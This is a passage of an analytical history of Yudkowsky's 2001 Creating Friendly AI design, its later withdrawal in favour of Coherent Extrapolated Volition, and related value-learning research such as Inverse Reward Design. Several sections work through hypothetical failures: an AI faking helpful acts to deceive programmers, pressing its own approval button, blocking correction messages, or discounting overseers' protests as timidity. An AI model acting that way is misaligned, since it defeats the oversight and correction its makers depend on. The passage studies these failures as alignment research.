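In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a post of 30 September 2008 from an autobiographical series, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that in late 2002 he looked back at his AI proposals and realised what they would have done if anyone had carried them out. These were the proposals of "Eliezer1997", as he called his earlier self, from the period when he expected a superintelligence to be good without help. They did not include CFAI, which was a year and a half old by late 2002.

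*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* criticizes "Eliezer2001", the Yudkowsky of 2001, more for his attitude than for his design. He had noticed the problem of Friendly AI but kept working towards building an AI anyway. He accepted in principle that the project could fail, much as a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt accepts that cars crash. He also didn't want to admit that he wasn't ready to write code, because AI researchers lose a great deal of status by admitting it.

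In late 2002 he decided to stop. He thought he should have followed the rule "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." In June he had defended CFAI by saying he could imagine nothing that would break it. Under the new rule that defence is worthless, because a person who doesn't understand the problem will also fail to imagine what could go wrong. He compared people who told him they didn't *know* that their plans couldn't work to someone asking how he could be so sure they wouldn't win the lottery. He didn't apply this criticism to causal validity semantics by name, but his own June argument had the same weakness.

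Yudkowsky wrote this account six years after the event, but a letter from the time supports it. In a May 2003 reply to Hibbard, he wrote that he could not produce any guidelines that would make an AI project safe unless the researcher understood the subject well enough to have written them unaided. CFAI had served as background to such a set of guidelines. But he was not yet rejecting the theory behind them, since he told Hibbard that he was working to complete it.

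He also did not give up on building an AI. A reader of the 2008 post asked whether the realisation had made him reconsider, and quoted a statement he had written on 9 December 2002. In it, he said he would like to see organisations try to enhance human intelligence, and would offer them his ideas if someone could find at least $100 million a year. He added that he would continue to work on AI because nobody was giving enough attention for that to happen and computers kept getting faster. The reader couldn't tell whether he had written this before or after he changed his mind.

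### A new account of what Friendliness contains

CFAI's working approximation of Friendliness relied on people's requests. By September 2003, Yudkowsky was using "volition" to mean something more abstract than a request. In *Constructing volition*, Yudkowsky (2003) defended a definition of a person's volition as the decision she would make with perfect information.

Let U(x) be the value she places on an outcome x, P(x|a) the probability she gives to x if she takes action a, and F(x|a) the frequency with which x really follows from a. Her actual decision depends on the sum of U(x) × P(x|a) over the outcomes. Her volition depends on the sum of U(x) × F(x|a), which keeps her values and replaces her beliefs with correct ones.

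Wei Dai, a computer engineer on the mailing list, objected that nobody can objectively separate a person's values (U) from their beliefs (P), because infinitely many other pairs of U and P would produce the same choices. In a single gamble, for instance, someone who values a prize at 10 and thinks she has a 20 per cent chance of winning will behave like someone who values it at 4 and thinks she has a 50 per cent chance, since the product is 2 in both cases. But if the true chance is 50 per cent, correcting their beliefs makes the gamble worth 5 to the first person and 2 to the second. The AI could not determine from their behaviour which of these volitions to serve.

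Yudkowsky answered that people's probabilities follow at least loose rules, which narrows the range of possible pairs. But his main reply was that an AI would not have to rely on people's choices. It could examine their brains, identify the systems that produce their decisions, and work out which parts function like values and which like beliefs.

Yudkowsky gave the example of someone choosing between two spinner wheels, the first one-tenth red and the second nine-tenths red. She says she would rather have chocolate ice cream if the first wheel lands on red than vanilla if the second does. If her beliefs match the wheels, and having no ice cream counts as zero, she must like chocolate more than nine times as much as vanilla. But she might instead prefer vanilla and have very odd beliefs about the wheels. Most people would guess that she prefers chocolate, and Yudkowsky thought that examining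 her mind would settle the question.

This is a good answer if a brain keeps its estimates of probability reasonably separate from its preferences. Yudkowsky expected the two to overlap, but he admitted that he had not studied the result Dai mentioned and was reasoning by intuition. Still, the proposal fitted what he had told Hibbard in May, that a finished theory must rest on things that physically exist. People's brains physically exist, and an AI could at least begin to study them without first knowing what its programmers meant by "valid".

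*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, of May 2004, developed the idea into a replacement for CFAI's account of Friendliness. Yudkowsky introduced it as an update to the part of the theory that describes what a Friendly AI should try to do. He considered this question harder in theory than keeping a well-specified goal intact while an AI rewrites itself, but easier than specifying a goal that would not automatically wipe out humanity. For example, an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He thought people spent too much time on what a Friendly AI should try to do because it was the easiest part to argue about.

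Yudkowsky explained volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A fulfils his request but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky thought that a genie that warned Fred about a dangerous wish, then granted it when he insisted, would be hard to distinguish morally from a murderer. He didn't want human beings to override their friends' requests, because they are bad at predicting another person's volition and too fond of running other people's lives.

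The AI would act on what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed. Yudkowsky used three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is.
- *Muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, as with someone who wouldn't want a banana if he had one and would complain if he didn't.
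- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now.

A strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about a specific future.

The main differences from CFAI are these:

| | CFAI, 2001 | *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, 2004 |
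|---|---|---|
| Where the AI starts | What its programmers say, and the causes of their saying it | The minds of all living people |
| What it means to help someone | Avoid involuntary harm and try to fulfil requests | Do what the person would decide with more knowledge and better thinking |
| How people's wishes combine | Altruistic preferences reinforce one another and selfish ones cancel out | Wishes count where they agree, according to their strength and clarity |
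| Who corrects the makers' mistakes | The AI, by working out what its makers intended or should have intended | Extrapolated humanity, by choosing better code |

Yudkowsky revised the new theory two days after writing the paper. He decided that the rules about agreement and influence described one kind of society people might like to live in, and that he had confused this with the starting procedure, which was meant only to find out what they wanted. He left both versions in the text and warned that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. He complained that nothing he had tried to write in the previous three years still matched his thinking by the time he published it. Taken literally, that includes CFAI, which he had published just under three years before.

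Much of the older thinking survived. The AI would still "renormalize" its own procedures. A young AI that found human wishes too chaotic to extrapolate would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in an orderly way rather than guess.

Yudkowsky still refused to give the programmers a larger say than anyone else, and defended this with a more provocative version of the Law of Programmer Symmetry. He imagined unusually careful al-Qaeda programmers asking themselves what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't do it. But they could advise him not to trust his present self, to extrapolate a wiser version of himself and to include the whole world, and he would give them the same advice.

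In CFAI, Yudkowsky had hoped that every competent team would end up with the same AI. He now accepted that different starting procedures might settle into different final procedures, each best by its own standard, and he was content with this as long as people ended up somewhere good to live.

### What became of the structure

Yudkowsky's verdict of "not even close" comes from the same history of his views. After admitting that there was a problem, he first asked what would happen if the programmers didn't get the goals right on their first try. That led him to the problem that CFAI illustrates with G3, and he looked for a measure of value that would stay correctable as the AI changed itself. He knew the mathematics but not the standard names, and "made up silly names" for his ideas.

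The silly names very probably include external reference semantics and causal validity semantics. He didn't name CFAI or explain what had been wrong with the theory. He was still pleased with the approach. Working on the architecture of a Friendly AI had given him a language for describing solutions, and he could see the foundations of extrapolated volition in his earlier writing.

In the new proposal, Yudkowsky wanted the programmers to write a starting procedure that was "well-defined in an engineering sense" and good enough to answer very complicated questions about what people would want, rather than leave the AI to work out what the programmers had meant. The AI could then use it to determine what procedure humankind would prefer to this one, or simply what code humankind would like it to run. The programmers were to aim for perfection but did not have to achieve it, because extrapolated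 humanity would correct their remaining mistakes.

This correction works only if the procedure is actually about people. Yudkowsky pointed out that someone could call a process a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" even if it imagined Fred replaced by a potted plant and interpreted the waving of its leaves. Such a procedure would not detect real people's objections to it. He therefore considered an outside check, a "Last Judge" who would approve or reject the predicted outcome before anyone set the AI irrevocably in motion. He was unsure whether the theory would need one, and he worried that the judge might veto a good future simply because it was strange, as someone from 1800 might have vetoed the year 2000.

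A post by Yudkowsky on 12 June 2004 shows more clearly how he had departed from the first layer of CFAI. Michael Roy Ames, another member of the list, had described collective volition as data that the AI would use to find out what people wanted. Yudkowsky objected that an AI with a fixed goal of satisfying human desires, which treated those desires as data, could succeed by altering people until they were easy to satisfy. He wanted the AI to regard its own decisions as an approximation of what extrapolated humankind would decide.

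He deliberately chose "decide" over "want". People don't consistently maximise anything, and they face choices that a list of wants doesn't settle, such as whether to use a decision theory that allows infinite values. In expected utility theory, wants are inferred from decisions that meet certain consistency conditions. An AI that asked what people would decide could therefore deal with questions about its own way of reasoning as well as about outcomes. He admitted that he didn't know how to define this formally.

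External reference semantics had treated the AI's goals as hypotheses about something outside it. Yudkowsky now denied that collective volition was "an external thing that an independent FAI tries to satisfy", which is hard to reconcile with the older idea. But his view was still close to causal validity semantics. In 2002 he had said the AI should be what the best possible programmer would have built, which also makes the AI an imperfect version of a better judgement. By June 2004 he had replaced the ideal programmer with extrapolated humankind, so he gave up programmer intent as the AI's standard sometime between those dates.

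By December 2008, Yudkowsky also put much more emphasis on keeping an AI's values stable. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, he wrote that he wanted an AI that never changed itself in a way that might change its values, with a guarantee strong enough to hold through a billion successive modifications. He also wrote that testing could not guarantee that programmers had given an AI the right values. In 2002, he had counted on testing a copy until it failed and then teaching it what it lacked.

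The programmers were still not supposed to choose the final values. The AI would combine the views that all humans might reach after full reflection, and would overwrite its own code with whatever had the most coherent support among them. As the title indicates, he left out his reasons. Some readers complained in the comments that he had published no visible progress on the theory since 2004.

### "Obsolete"

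In a notice on his homepage, as quoted by Tiiba, Yudkowsky called most of his old writing "horrifically obsolete" and told readers to assume that a different person of the same name had written anything from 2001 or earlier. He called 2002 and 2003 "an iffy call". The notice did not mention CFAI, but CFAI dates from 2001 and so was covered. His defence of it in June 2002 and his concession to Hibbard in May 2003 fall in the doubtful years, and the 2004 paper is too late to be covered. Tiiba asked which ideas he had given up and what had replaced them, since most of his important writing on AI was old. The reader who replied explained only the change of view about objective morality, which had come before CFAI.

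In a blog comment, probably from 2009, Yudkowsky wrote that CFAI was obsolete and that nothing in it was his current thinking unless he explicitly said so. He thought everything in it had been superseded by *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, one of his blog posts or a good AI textbook.

This covers the structure as well as the content and is the clearest withdrawal of the whole design. But an idea can be superseded without being wrong. For example, a textbook supersedes CFAI's arithmetic of goals and subgoals because it explains the same thing better. Yudkowsky didn't say which of the three replacements superseded causal validity semantics, or whether he now thought it could never have worked.

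Another LessWrong commenter was harsher, calling the design chapter, which contains the three layers, mostly premature and non-technical speculation that didn't seem to carry over to building anything. He allowed that it might have been a step towards a more rigorous design. He thought that CFAI's opening chapters were still relevant, but that later blog posts had mostly overtaken them, and that its chapter on goals was a home-made version of expected utility. He had read CFAI only once, a year and a half earlier, and warned that he might have made mistakes.

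Some people connected with the Institute disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether CFAI was worth reading. In about 2011 someone noticed that the Institute's FAQ still linked to it and asked about this in a LessWrong thread, *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*. One commenter answered that Yudkowsky did not think it was worth reading, but that Michael Anissimov, who worked for the Institute, did. Another agreed that CFAI was obsolete but knew a few people at the Institute who thought it made important points found nowhere else. A third recommended it to anyone who wanted to understand why Yudkowsky had proposed extrapolated volition, and attributed his habit of condemning or deleting his old work to "brand control".

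None of the replies defended the three layers as a design to build. One commenter wrote that the Institute had no fixed doctrine, but that its thinking clustered around ideas like the 2004 proposal, with general agreement that an AI should extrapolate people's wishes and not carry them out literally. Another had the impression that CFAI lacked the mathematical rigour the Institute had come to want. Someone in the thread also mentions a detailed criticism by a commenter called Starglider, but the replies that call CFAI obsolete don't go into its faults.

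A newcomer could easily miss the withdrawal. Alex_Altair's summary on the Alignment Forum, *Creating Friendly AI*, describes the three layers in the present tense and lists the stage of development at which an AI begins to need each one.

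## Why the design does not secure what the programmers meant

Yudkowsky withdrew CFAI without publishing an account of what was wrong with its three layers. He came closest in later essays on other proposals, where he criticized a teaching method that CFAI also relies on. Hibbard had complained earlier about CFAI's undefined terms. Other faults follow from CFAI's own text, though neither man appears to have published the reasoning. All these faults affect whether the AI would end up wanting what its programmers meant, even where they had said it badly.

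### Picking out what the programmers mean

Programmers teach an AI built on the design about Friendliness by typing "You have been Friendly" when it does something good and "You have been unFriendly" when it does something bad. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat these messages as evidence about something the programmers know. But the AI has to work out what the messages are evidence about. Friendliness could be what the programmers mean, what they type, or whatever causes an approving message to appear.

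| What happens | Friendly, if that is what the programmers mean? | Friendly, if that is what the programmers type? | Friendly, if that is whatever causes the message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI helps someone, and a programmer sees this and types her approval | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The AI fakes the help, and the deceived programmer types her approval | No | Yes | Yes |
| The AI sends the approving message itself | No | No | Yes |

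While the AI is young, only the case in the top row occurs, so all three readings fit every message it has received. The cases in the other rows become possible once it can deceive people or operate the keyboard, and by then it may be too powerful to stop.

In *Magical Categories*, a blog post of August 2008, Yudkowsky argued that the same labelled examples can fit more than one concept. He was criticising Hibbard's 2001 plan to train machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then to build their values on that recognition. He imagined a training set with three smiles as positive examples and eight pictures of frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. If the AI later came across a molecular smiley face, it could classify the face as a smile or not, and either choice would agree with every training label.

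A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels can take 2^65,536 forms. Every way of sorting those images into positive and negative is a separate concept, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. No realistic number of examples would rule out all but one, so which concept the learner acquires depends almost entirely on its inductive bias, its built-in preference for some concepts over others.

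Hibbard thought this was unfair. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he accused Yudkowsky of caring more about dramatic effect than truth, and of confusing one particular algorithm with reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates an AI's motives from its means. In another reply, quoted by Yudkowsky, he wrote that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than people do and would certainly not be fooled by molecular pictures.

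Yudkowsky answered that telling the two kinds of picture apart is trivial, since their pixels differ. Classifying a new case is harder, because people do it using values they may never have had to apply before. An AI that had seen only living and dead people from ancient Greece could not learn from those examples whether it is murder to switch off a brain-damaged patient's life support. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in this case had no effect on how the examples were labeled.

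Machine learning has turned out to match human concepts better than the counting argument suggests, which favours Hibbard on this point. Readers of the essay have reported that a modern language model correctly rejects the molecular smiley faces when asked about them. Yudkowsky also ridiculed the idea of making a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing games, and leading chess programs now use neural networks to evaluate positions. Still, a correct answer shows only that a system has the concept. The system might be pursuing something else, such as the approval of the people who rate its answers.

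Yudkowsky concluded in the essay that a solution would have to go beyond both learning from human-labeled examples and using human-written definitions. He did not direct the essay at CFAI, but CFAI's first layer, in its simplest form, learns from labels.

Yudkowsky came closer to describing the problem of the keyboard in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, a 2016 page on the online encyclopaedia Arbital. One person puts objects on a pedestal in front of an AI's camera, and another presses a button when she sees a strawberry. They want the AI to learn to put strawberries on the pedestal. Each press ends a chain of causes that runs from the strawberry through her eyes and her judgement to her finger, and they can indicate the strawberry only through the later links in that chain. A capable enough AI could get the button pressed without a real strawberry, by making a realistic plastic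 one or a little robot that presses the button.

The wrong concepts also tend to fit the data better. Suppose the woman slips on a banana peel and accidentally presses the button when there is a scarf on the pedestal. Strawberries can't explain this press, but the concept "whatever makes someone or something press the button" explains both it and all the correct presses. If the AI experiments by pressing the button itself, the result will again support the wrong concept. Adding a third person with an override button would not solve the problem, because the AI could fool or get round that person too.

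Yudkowsky had seen part of this danger in 2001. He warned that unless the designer was very careful, goals with adjustable probabilities would probably be "mere proxies" for whatever signals adjusted them. He planned to teach the AI the difference between a programmer's mind and her keystrokes by letting it watch her correct typing errors. But she types the corrections too, so an AI that takes Friendliness to be whatever the programmers type last would do just as well in this lesson. She could add "By Friendliness we mean what we mean, not what we type", but that is another typed message, open to the same three readings.

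The following argument extends the 2016 argument beyond what Yudkowsky published. Even if the AI had a complete and accurate causal model containing the programmer's intention, the slip of her finger and the keystrokes, it would still have to take one part of that model as its goal. More accurate predictions can't determine which part, because an AI with any of the three goals could use the same model and predict the same messages.

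CFAI's best reply comes from its example of a traffic-control AI, whose programmers tell it, separately for each of thousands of vehicles, to get that vehicle to its destination at 40 miles per hour. If the AI thinks its goal has any stable nature, it will expect the same of the next vehicle before anyone says so. To avoid this expectation, it would have to believe that the goal itself changes when a programmer speaks, which Yudkowsky considered a very odd belief for an AI to reach. This is a good reason for an AI not to identify its goal with what the programmers type, but a much weaker reason not to identify it with whatever causes the message, because a programmer's psychology and the workings of a keyboard are quite stable too.

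In 2016, Yudkowsky saw three possible ways to address the problem. The AI could stay close to the approved examples, down to buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. It could describe the rival concepts and ask people which they meant, without trying them out. Or its designers could make it learn a simple, direct relation between the object and the label that did not pass through a model of the person pressing the button, though he worried that the AI might still learn the forbidden concept, encoded as an extremely complicated property of the strawberry. CFAI's design had the AI check with its programmers when in doubt, but it had no comparable restriction on what the AI could learn from their answers.

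### When the AI has the wrong account of error

Even if the AI takes the right thing as its goal, it learns about that goal from people who make mistakes, so it needs a model of how their statements can be wrong. In one of CFAI's worked examples, an AI first gives an action a 10 per cent probability of being unFriendly. A programmer's warning raises this to 99.9 per cent, because the AI assumes that programmers almost never give false warnings.

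Suppose that only this assumption changes. The AI has come to think its programmers are timid, so that they object to 60 per cent of good plans as well as 90 per cent of bad ones. Out of 100,000 plans, 10,000 are bad and draw 9,000 protests, while 90,000 are good and draw 54,000. The probability that a plan is bad, given a protest, is then

9,000 / (9,000 + 54,000) = 14.3 per cent.

A protest that would have nearly settled the matter now raises the probability by about four percentage points. If the AI thought its programmers were selfish and objected to 95 per cent of good plans, their protest would slightly reassure it, and the probability would fall from 10 per cent to 9.5. In both cases the AI still treats the protest as evidence, as the design requires.

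Protesting repeatedly might not help the programmers either. If each protest were independent evidence, the AI would need six from the timid programmers before it thought the plan was probably bad. But if the same timidity causes all six, the last five add little or no evidence.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hibbard appears to have published such a calculation. Yudkowsky came close when he discussed anchors, the statements by which programmers tell the AI that something is wrong for reasons they can't fully explain. He warned that if programmers issued many anchors because they were nervous, the AI would correctly trace them all to that nervousness. If it had independent reason to think the nervousness was mistaken, it would discount them all, however strongly the programmers had put them.

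The AI can check its account of error where it has another source of information. If the programmers claim 99 per cent confidence in 100 statements about the physical world and only 95 turn out to be true, it can treat their "99 per cent" as 95 in future. It can't easily do this with Friendliness, since it depends on the programmers to learn which plans are good. Suppose it has proposed 1,000 plans and heard 90 protests. At least two accounts fit:

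| | Reliable programmers | Timid programmers |
|---|---|---|
| Bad plans | 100 | 20 |
| Protests against bad plans | 90 | 18 |
| Protests against good plans | 0 | 72 |
| Total protests | 90 | 90 |
| Chance that a plan they protest against is bad | 100 per cent | 20 per cent |

The AI can't determine which account is right by counting protests. It could study the programmers' psychology and perhaps find that fear caused a particular protest. But it would still have to decide whether the fear had distorted their judgement or had helped them notice that something was wrong. That depends partly on whether the plan was bad, which is what the AI was trying to find out. Wei Dai had raised a similar difficulty in 2003 about distinguishing a person's beliefs from her values.

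Yudkowsky had two good replies. First, if the thought "they are only nervous" is more likely to be a sign of a fault in the AI than in the programmers, the programmers can give the AI an ethical injunction against acting on it. Second, the stakes are unequal. If the programmers have a 14.3 per cent chance of being right, they are six times as likely to be wrong. But under the rule he taught Aileen in 2002, the AI should still go along with them if wrongly defying them would be more than six times as bad as wrongly obeying them, which could easily be the case when the plan is to remake the world.

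These replies work best with a young AI. Yudkowsky expected almost all injunctions to stop working once the AI could predict anything its programmers might say. This did not alarm him, because he thought a superintelligence would by then no longer make the errors that the injunctions guarded against. An AI with the wrong account of human error might also conclude that it no longer makes those errors. It would then be discounting objections from the same people who taught it how bad each outcome would be.

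### An ideal that nobody defined

CFAI's third layer lets the AI look past what its programmers say to what a "normative" human would say, or to the AI that better programmers would have built. Yudkowsky had conceded to Hibbard that he still needed to define such terms, but he could have done that later. A more serious problem arises if several reasonable ways of idealising the same person give different answers.

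Suppose a programmer values mercy but also thinks people should get what they deserve, and the AI tries to work out what she would believe without her errors. If it starts with mercy, it may remove her wish to punish as a remnant of anger, but if it starts with desert, it may remove her leniency as squeamishness. Each idealised version of her approves of the steps that led to it and thinks the other version went wrong. Yudkowsky suggested that where people have a trait to different degrees, the AI should take the traits its philosophy recognises as good and increase them to the top of the human range or beyond. But in this example, the AI doesn't yet know which philosophy it should use.

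The example is invented, but Yudkowsky reported something similar about himself. He spent a year or two basing his decisions entirely on the possibility that an objective morality exists, before returning to ordinary altruism. In a footnote, he traced the change to how he combined this possibility with the possibility that no objective morality exists. He had first let the former override the latter, and later gave weight to both. He wrote, "Sometimes, the ordering of the graph makes a big difference". He was not sure whether an AI should settle such questions by a general rule, case by case, or by its goals.

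Yudkowsky's 2004 paper has the same difficulty on a larger scale. He imagined Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asked what code Fred would want a Friendly AI to have. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and Yudkowsky thought different possible histories of Fred would probably produce different AIs. In another case, Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but says it is because Steve is hurting people. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, so Yudkowsky reduces the hatred in his model of Fred and finds that Fred would be horrified by his earlier decision.

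This result is convincing, but it depends on Fred's disapproval of hatred. If he instead thought squeamishness was never a good reason to spare an enemy, the same procedure might reduce his squeamishness and leave his hatred intact.

The phrase "the AI that the best possible programmer would have built" is also ambiguous. By his own later account, Yudkowsky was not ready to build an AI in 2001 and should have recognised this. A wiser version of him would therefore not have built one yet. An AI based on CFAI that asked what its wiser makers would have built could reasonably conclude that they would have built nothing, and might then shut itself down. Or it might suppose that they would have built a better AI ten years later, and try to become that one. CFAI has no rule for choosing between these readings.

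Yudkowsky deliberately left the ideal unspecified. Any quick answer written into the code would be another goal that was correct by definition, so he wanted the AI to have a method for working out the ideal. But his hope that every competent team would end up with the same AI assumes that their methods of idealisation produce the same result.

These methods may not have to agree on everything. Almost any sensible way of idealising a programmer would condemn turning the Midwest into copies of him, so an AI with a vague ideal could still catch the worst errors. That is an advantage over an AI that answers "So what?". The vagueness is a bigger problem in cases where the programmers have given no guidance, which Yudkowsky also intended the third layer to settle.

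### What has to be right before correction starts

CFAI includes a timetable for the layers. By the time an AI can resist changes to its goals, it must already regard them as uncertain, behave as though they could be wrong, and believe that the programmers usually know the right ones. The programmers have to get these features right while they can still change the AI from outside. Later they can use these features to correct other mistakes, but they can't rely on them to correct a mistake in the features themselves. Yudkowsky wanted a design that could tolerate "ludicrous amounts of programmer error", but how much error this one can tolerate depends on where the errors are.

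Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to assume that a programmer's later statements usually override her earlier ones. If she gets this backwards, the AI will give more weight to earlier statements. When she tells it to reverse the rule, it will give her instruction less weight because the instruction came after the rule, and each further attempt will have the same problem. She can edit the code while the AI is primitive, but Alex_Altair notes in his summary that once the AI rewrites itself, programmers can no longer make arbitrary, isolated changes that last.

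Yudkowsky did not give this example, but he described a stranger one in a footnote. An AI that has only the first layer might learn about the third layer from its programmers and build it for itself, while giving their statements a 10 per cent chance of being true, or even 1 per cent. With no other source of information, it would behave as if it gave them a 90 or 99 per cent chance. The programmers would see nothing wrong. But the original doubt might be protected from correction by the new layer, and might be great enough to end the AI's cooperation. If the AI later found a rival source that it trusted at 2 per cent, that source could outweigh programmers whom it trusted at 1 per cent. Yudkowsky's remedy was to install the third layer before the AI could modify itself.

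The programmers may have very little time, because the third layer is possible only once the AI knows about its own source code. Yudkowsky also thought that a young AI might be unable to make useful judgements about the causes of human morality. But when it could rapidly become superintelligent would depend on its computing power and its skill at rewriting itself, not on how much it knew about Friendliness. He conceded that its moral knowledge might still be "basically useless" by then.

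Hibbard pointed out that learning needs some values to guide it. CFAI's best answer is that the AI needs only a few to begin with. Yudkowsky thought it would be enough to start from the belief that altruism is good and rationalisation is bad, wherever that belief came from. This is far easier to get right than a complete morality.

The AI needs more than this at the start. It must have already decided to look for an answer that doesn't depend on its programmers, and to absorb and correct their philosophy. It also needs a prejudice against circular logic, protection against extraneous causes, a process of self-examination complex enough not to justify itself by accident, and various injunctions. CFAI does not show which of these could be faulty and still leave the AI able to repair the rest.

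Yudkowsky planned to look for gaps with wisdom tournaments. The programmers might ask an AI what it would have done if it had met a problem requiring a layer it didn't yet have, and he hoped the question alone might lead it to invent the layer. If it was about to improve too quickly, they could ask it to wait while they caught up, which he called a "controlled ascent". The prospect made him "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous". An AI with a fault in these foundations might not agree to wait.

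### The lack of a mathematical specification

A mathematical specification could have exposed some of these weaknesses. Yudkowsky defined external reference semantics as the "behaviors and mindset" that go with the idea that goals can be wrong. This definition explains what he wanted but does not determine which programs have the property.

Yudkowsky listed four requirements for a system with probabilistic goals: its goals must have probabilities, these must affect the value of its subgoals, they must sometimes change, and the system must be able to imagine a future in which they have changed. He himself pointed out that a system could meet all four while simply wanting several things with different strengths, which changed when certain events happened, and that "calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one."

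One AI lowers the probability of a goal from 0.9 to 0.1 because a programmer's message is evidence against it. Another lowers the strength of a desire from 0.9 to 0.1 because receiving the message triggers the change. Their records could be identical as long as neither can interfere with the keyboard. Once they can, the first AI has a reason to let the message through, since it may learn something, while the second has a reason to block it, the same one that led the AI with goal G3 to block its deletion. Yudkowsky saw this difference, but he gave no formal definition that separates the two cases and no experiment that would tell them apart in advance.

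A specification would have to state what the AI believes about its programmers, what messages it can receive and what it can do about those messages. Someone could then try to prove that blocking a message never looks better to the AI than receiving it. The result would depend on the AI's account of human error. In the timid-programmer example, an AI that thinks obeying a mistaken protest is as bad as defying a correct one will carry on after a protest, and it will see little value in hearing one.

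Yudkowsky had a reason for avoiding neat definitions. He criticized the "crystalline fragility" of older AI research, and he expected a real AI to build flexible concepts from experience, with only its sensory level written directly in code. He said his diagrams resembled the AI's thoughts about as closely as a flowchart resembles a programmer's mind. No such AI existed in 2001, so he could hardly have written out its concept of Friendliness. But researchers could still have studied a much simpler system with a small set of possible goals and an unreliable teacher.

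By 2004, Yudkowsky gave far more weight to technical understanding. He warned that a team might learn how to keep an AI's goal intact through repeated self-modification without knowing how to choose a goal "that does what the programmer thinks it does". His example was an AI that gets a reward whenever it pleases its users and eventually fills the solar system with ever-larger numbers representing its total reward. Without a technical solution, he wrote, the designer's intentions would be irrelevant to the outcome.

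On the 2016 page, Yudkowsky proposed a small test of the kind that CFAI lacked. It uses a toy model in which a simulated labeller makes systematic mistakes and the AI can press the labelling button directly. After training, the experimenters could imitate an AI that is gaining abilities by introducing new patterns in the labeller's behaviour or new ways to manipulate the button. They could then see whether the AI still tried to produce strawberries or had begun to aim to get the button pressed.

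## The same idea in later mathematical models

In 2016 and 2017, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built simple mathematical models of the kind CFAI lacked. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the computer scientist Stuart Russell worked on all of the main papers. The machines in these models don't know exactly what they should maximise, and they treat what people do or write as evidence about it. The models were precise enough for researchers to prove when such a machine accepts correction and to construct cases in which it resists.

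The idea is very close to CFAI's first layer, but no source shows that the group took it from there. Neither *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) nor *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites CFAI. *Inverse Reward Design* relates its approach to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers someone's goals from her behaviour. It also draws on research into how listeners work out a speaker's meaning from what she could have said but didn't. *The Off-Switch Game* does cite a 2015 paper that Yudkowsky co-wrote, so the group knew some of his later work on the problem.

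### A written goal as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* opens with an engineer, Alice, who is building a robot to cross open ground. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function (a rule that scores possible outcomes) that favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. Later the robot comes across lava, which Alice never considered. Her function gives lava an arbitrary score, so a robot that follows the function literally may drive into it.

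Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that the robot treat the written reward as an observation about the reward Alice intended, and interpret it in the context of the environment she had in mind. They assumed that a designer tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour, by her own true standards, in the training environment. Let w be a candidate for the true reward, w̃ the reward she wrote, and φ̃ the average features of the robot's behaviour when it follows w̃ in training, such as how much grass it crosses. Then

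P(w | w̃, training environment) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Here P(w) is how plausible the candidate was beforehand, and w·φ̃ is the score it gives to the behaviour that Alice's reward produced. β measures how good she is at designing rewards, and if it is zero, the robot learns nothing from her choice. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward she might have written, so a candidate does not become more probable just because it scores all behaviour highly.

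There was no lava in training, so the robot would have crossed none there whatever Alice had written. The weight that a candidate gives to lava is therefore always multiplied by zero, and it drops out of the formula in both w·φ̃ and Z(w). If the robot began with no idea whether lava was good or bad, it should still have none, even though Alice's function contains a definite number for it.

This doubt alone doesn't make the robot careful. If lava is equally likely to be worth +5 or −5, its average value is zero, and a robot that maximises expected reward will cross it whenever that is the shortest way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot draw a sample of candidate rewards and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample.

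The researchers tested a robot that doubted its written reward against one that took the reward literally, in a simulated grid called Lavaland. They measured how often each robot entered lava. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while the test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. In the simplest version, the robots could recognise lava but the written reward didn't penalise it. In another, two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training, but at test time one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The robot that doubted its reward entered lava less often in both versions.

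In a harder version, the robot saw each square only as 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain, and it had no built-in way to identify lava. It still avoided lava more often than the literal robot. Both robots did worse when Alice first trained a classifier to label every square as dirt, grass or target and then wrote her reward in terms of those labels. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, so the robot that was uncertain about the reward had to handle labelling errors as well.

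Lavaland shows that the idea can work in a program, which CFAI never did, but the grid is very simple and the researchers acknowledged the method's limits. A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, and they expected it would need to ask the designer follow-up questions. The candidate rewards must also include the true reward or something close to it. The researchers modelled Alice's mistakes as independent random errors and left systematic bias for later work. A designer who is timid about everything, like the programmers in the earlier example of a faulty account of error, would mislead this robot too.

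A follow-up paper, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), kept the assumption that the designer's reward works approximately as she wants in training. It allowed the set of possible true rewards to differ from the set of rewards she could write, so the robot could consider intentions she could not express.

### A robot that works for someone else's reward

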